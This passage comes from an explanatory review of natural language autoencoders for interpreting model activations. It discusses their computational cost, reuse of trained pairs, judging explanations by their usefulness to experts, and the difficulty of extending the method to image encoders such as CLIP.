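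The method also takes a lot of computation. For Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, the reinforcement stage took 36 hours on 16 high-end processors. Describing one activation then requires generating hundreds of tokens, whereas a sparse autoencoder needs only one pass through a small network. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a text longer than about ten thousand tokens. Reusing a trained pair saves some of the computation. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found that a trained pair also worked on lightly retrained versions of the same model, with a noticeable loss of quality only for the largest model they tested.

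Other groups train language models to answer questions about activations. In *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, Barez calls this a "bitter lesson" approach because it relies on scaling up learned systems instead of designing analysis methods by hand. He worries that a system trained to predict accurately may give answers that sound right but don't help experts catch errors. He proposes judging explanations by whether experts can use them to find and correct mistakes. This test would also suit natural language autoencoders.

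### Could the same thing work for image models?

An image encoder such as DINOv2 does not output text, so a copy of it could not serve as the verbalizer, but a language model connected to the encoder could. Ferrando and colleagues came close to this when they used Gemma 3 to describe latents, but they took the latents from an existing dictionary and did not train a second model to reconstruct activations from the descriptions.

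CLIP already has half of what such a system needs, because its text encoder maps captions into the same embedding space as pictures. A language model could learn to write captions whose embeddings are as close as possible to a picture's. However, these captions would describe only CLIP's final output, and they would inherit CLIP's associations between words and pictures.

Describing individual patches would take much more text. The CLIP model in *A suite of Vision Sparse Autoencoders* produces 257 tokens per picture, so descriptions of 500 tokens each would add up to about 128,000 tokens of text for a single picture and layer. Some visual features may also be hard to put into words. A curve detector's preferred angle is easier to plot than to describe, and a reconstructor given the description "a slightly tilted curve" cannot recover the exact angle.
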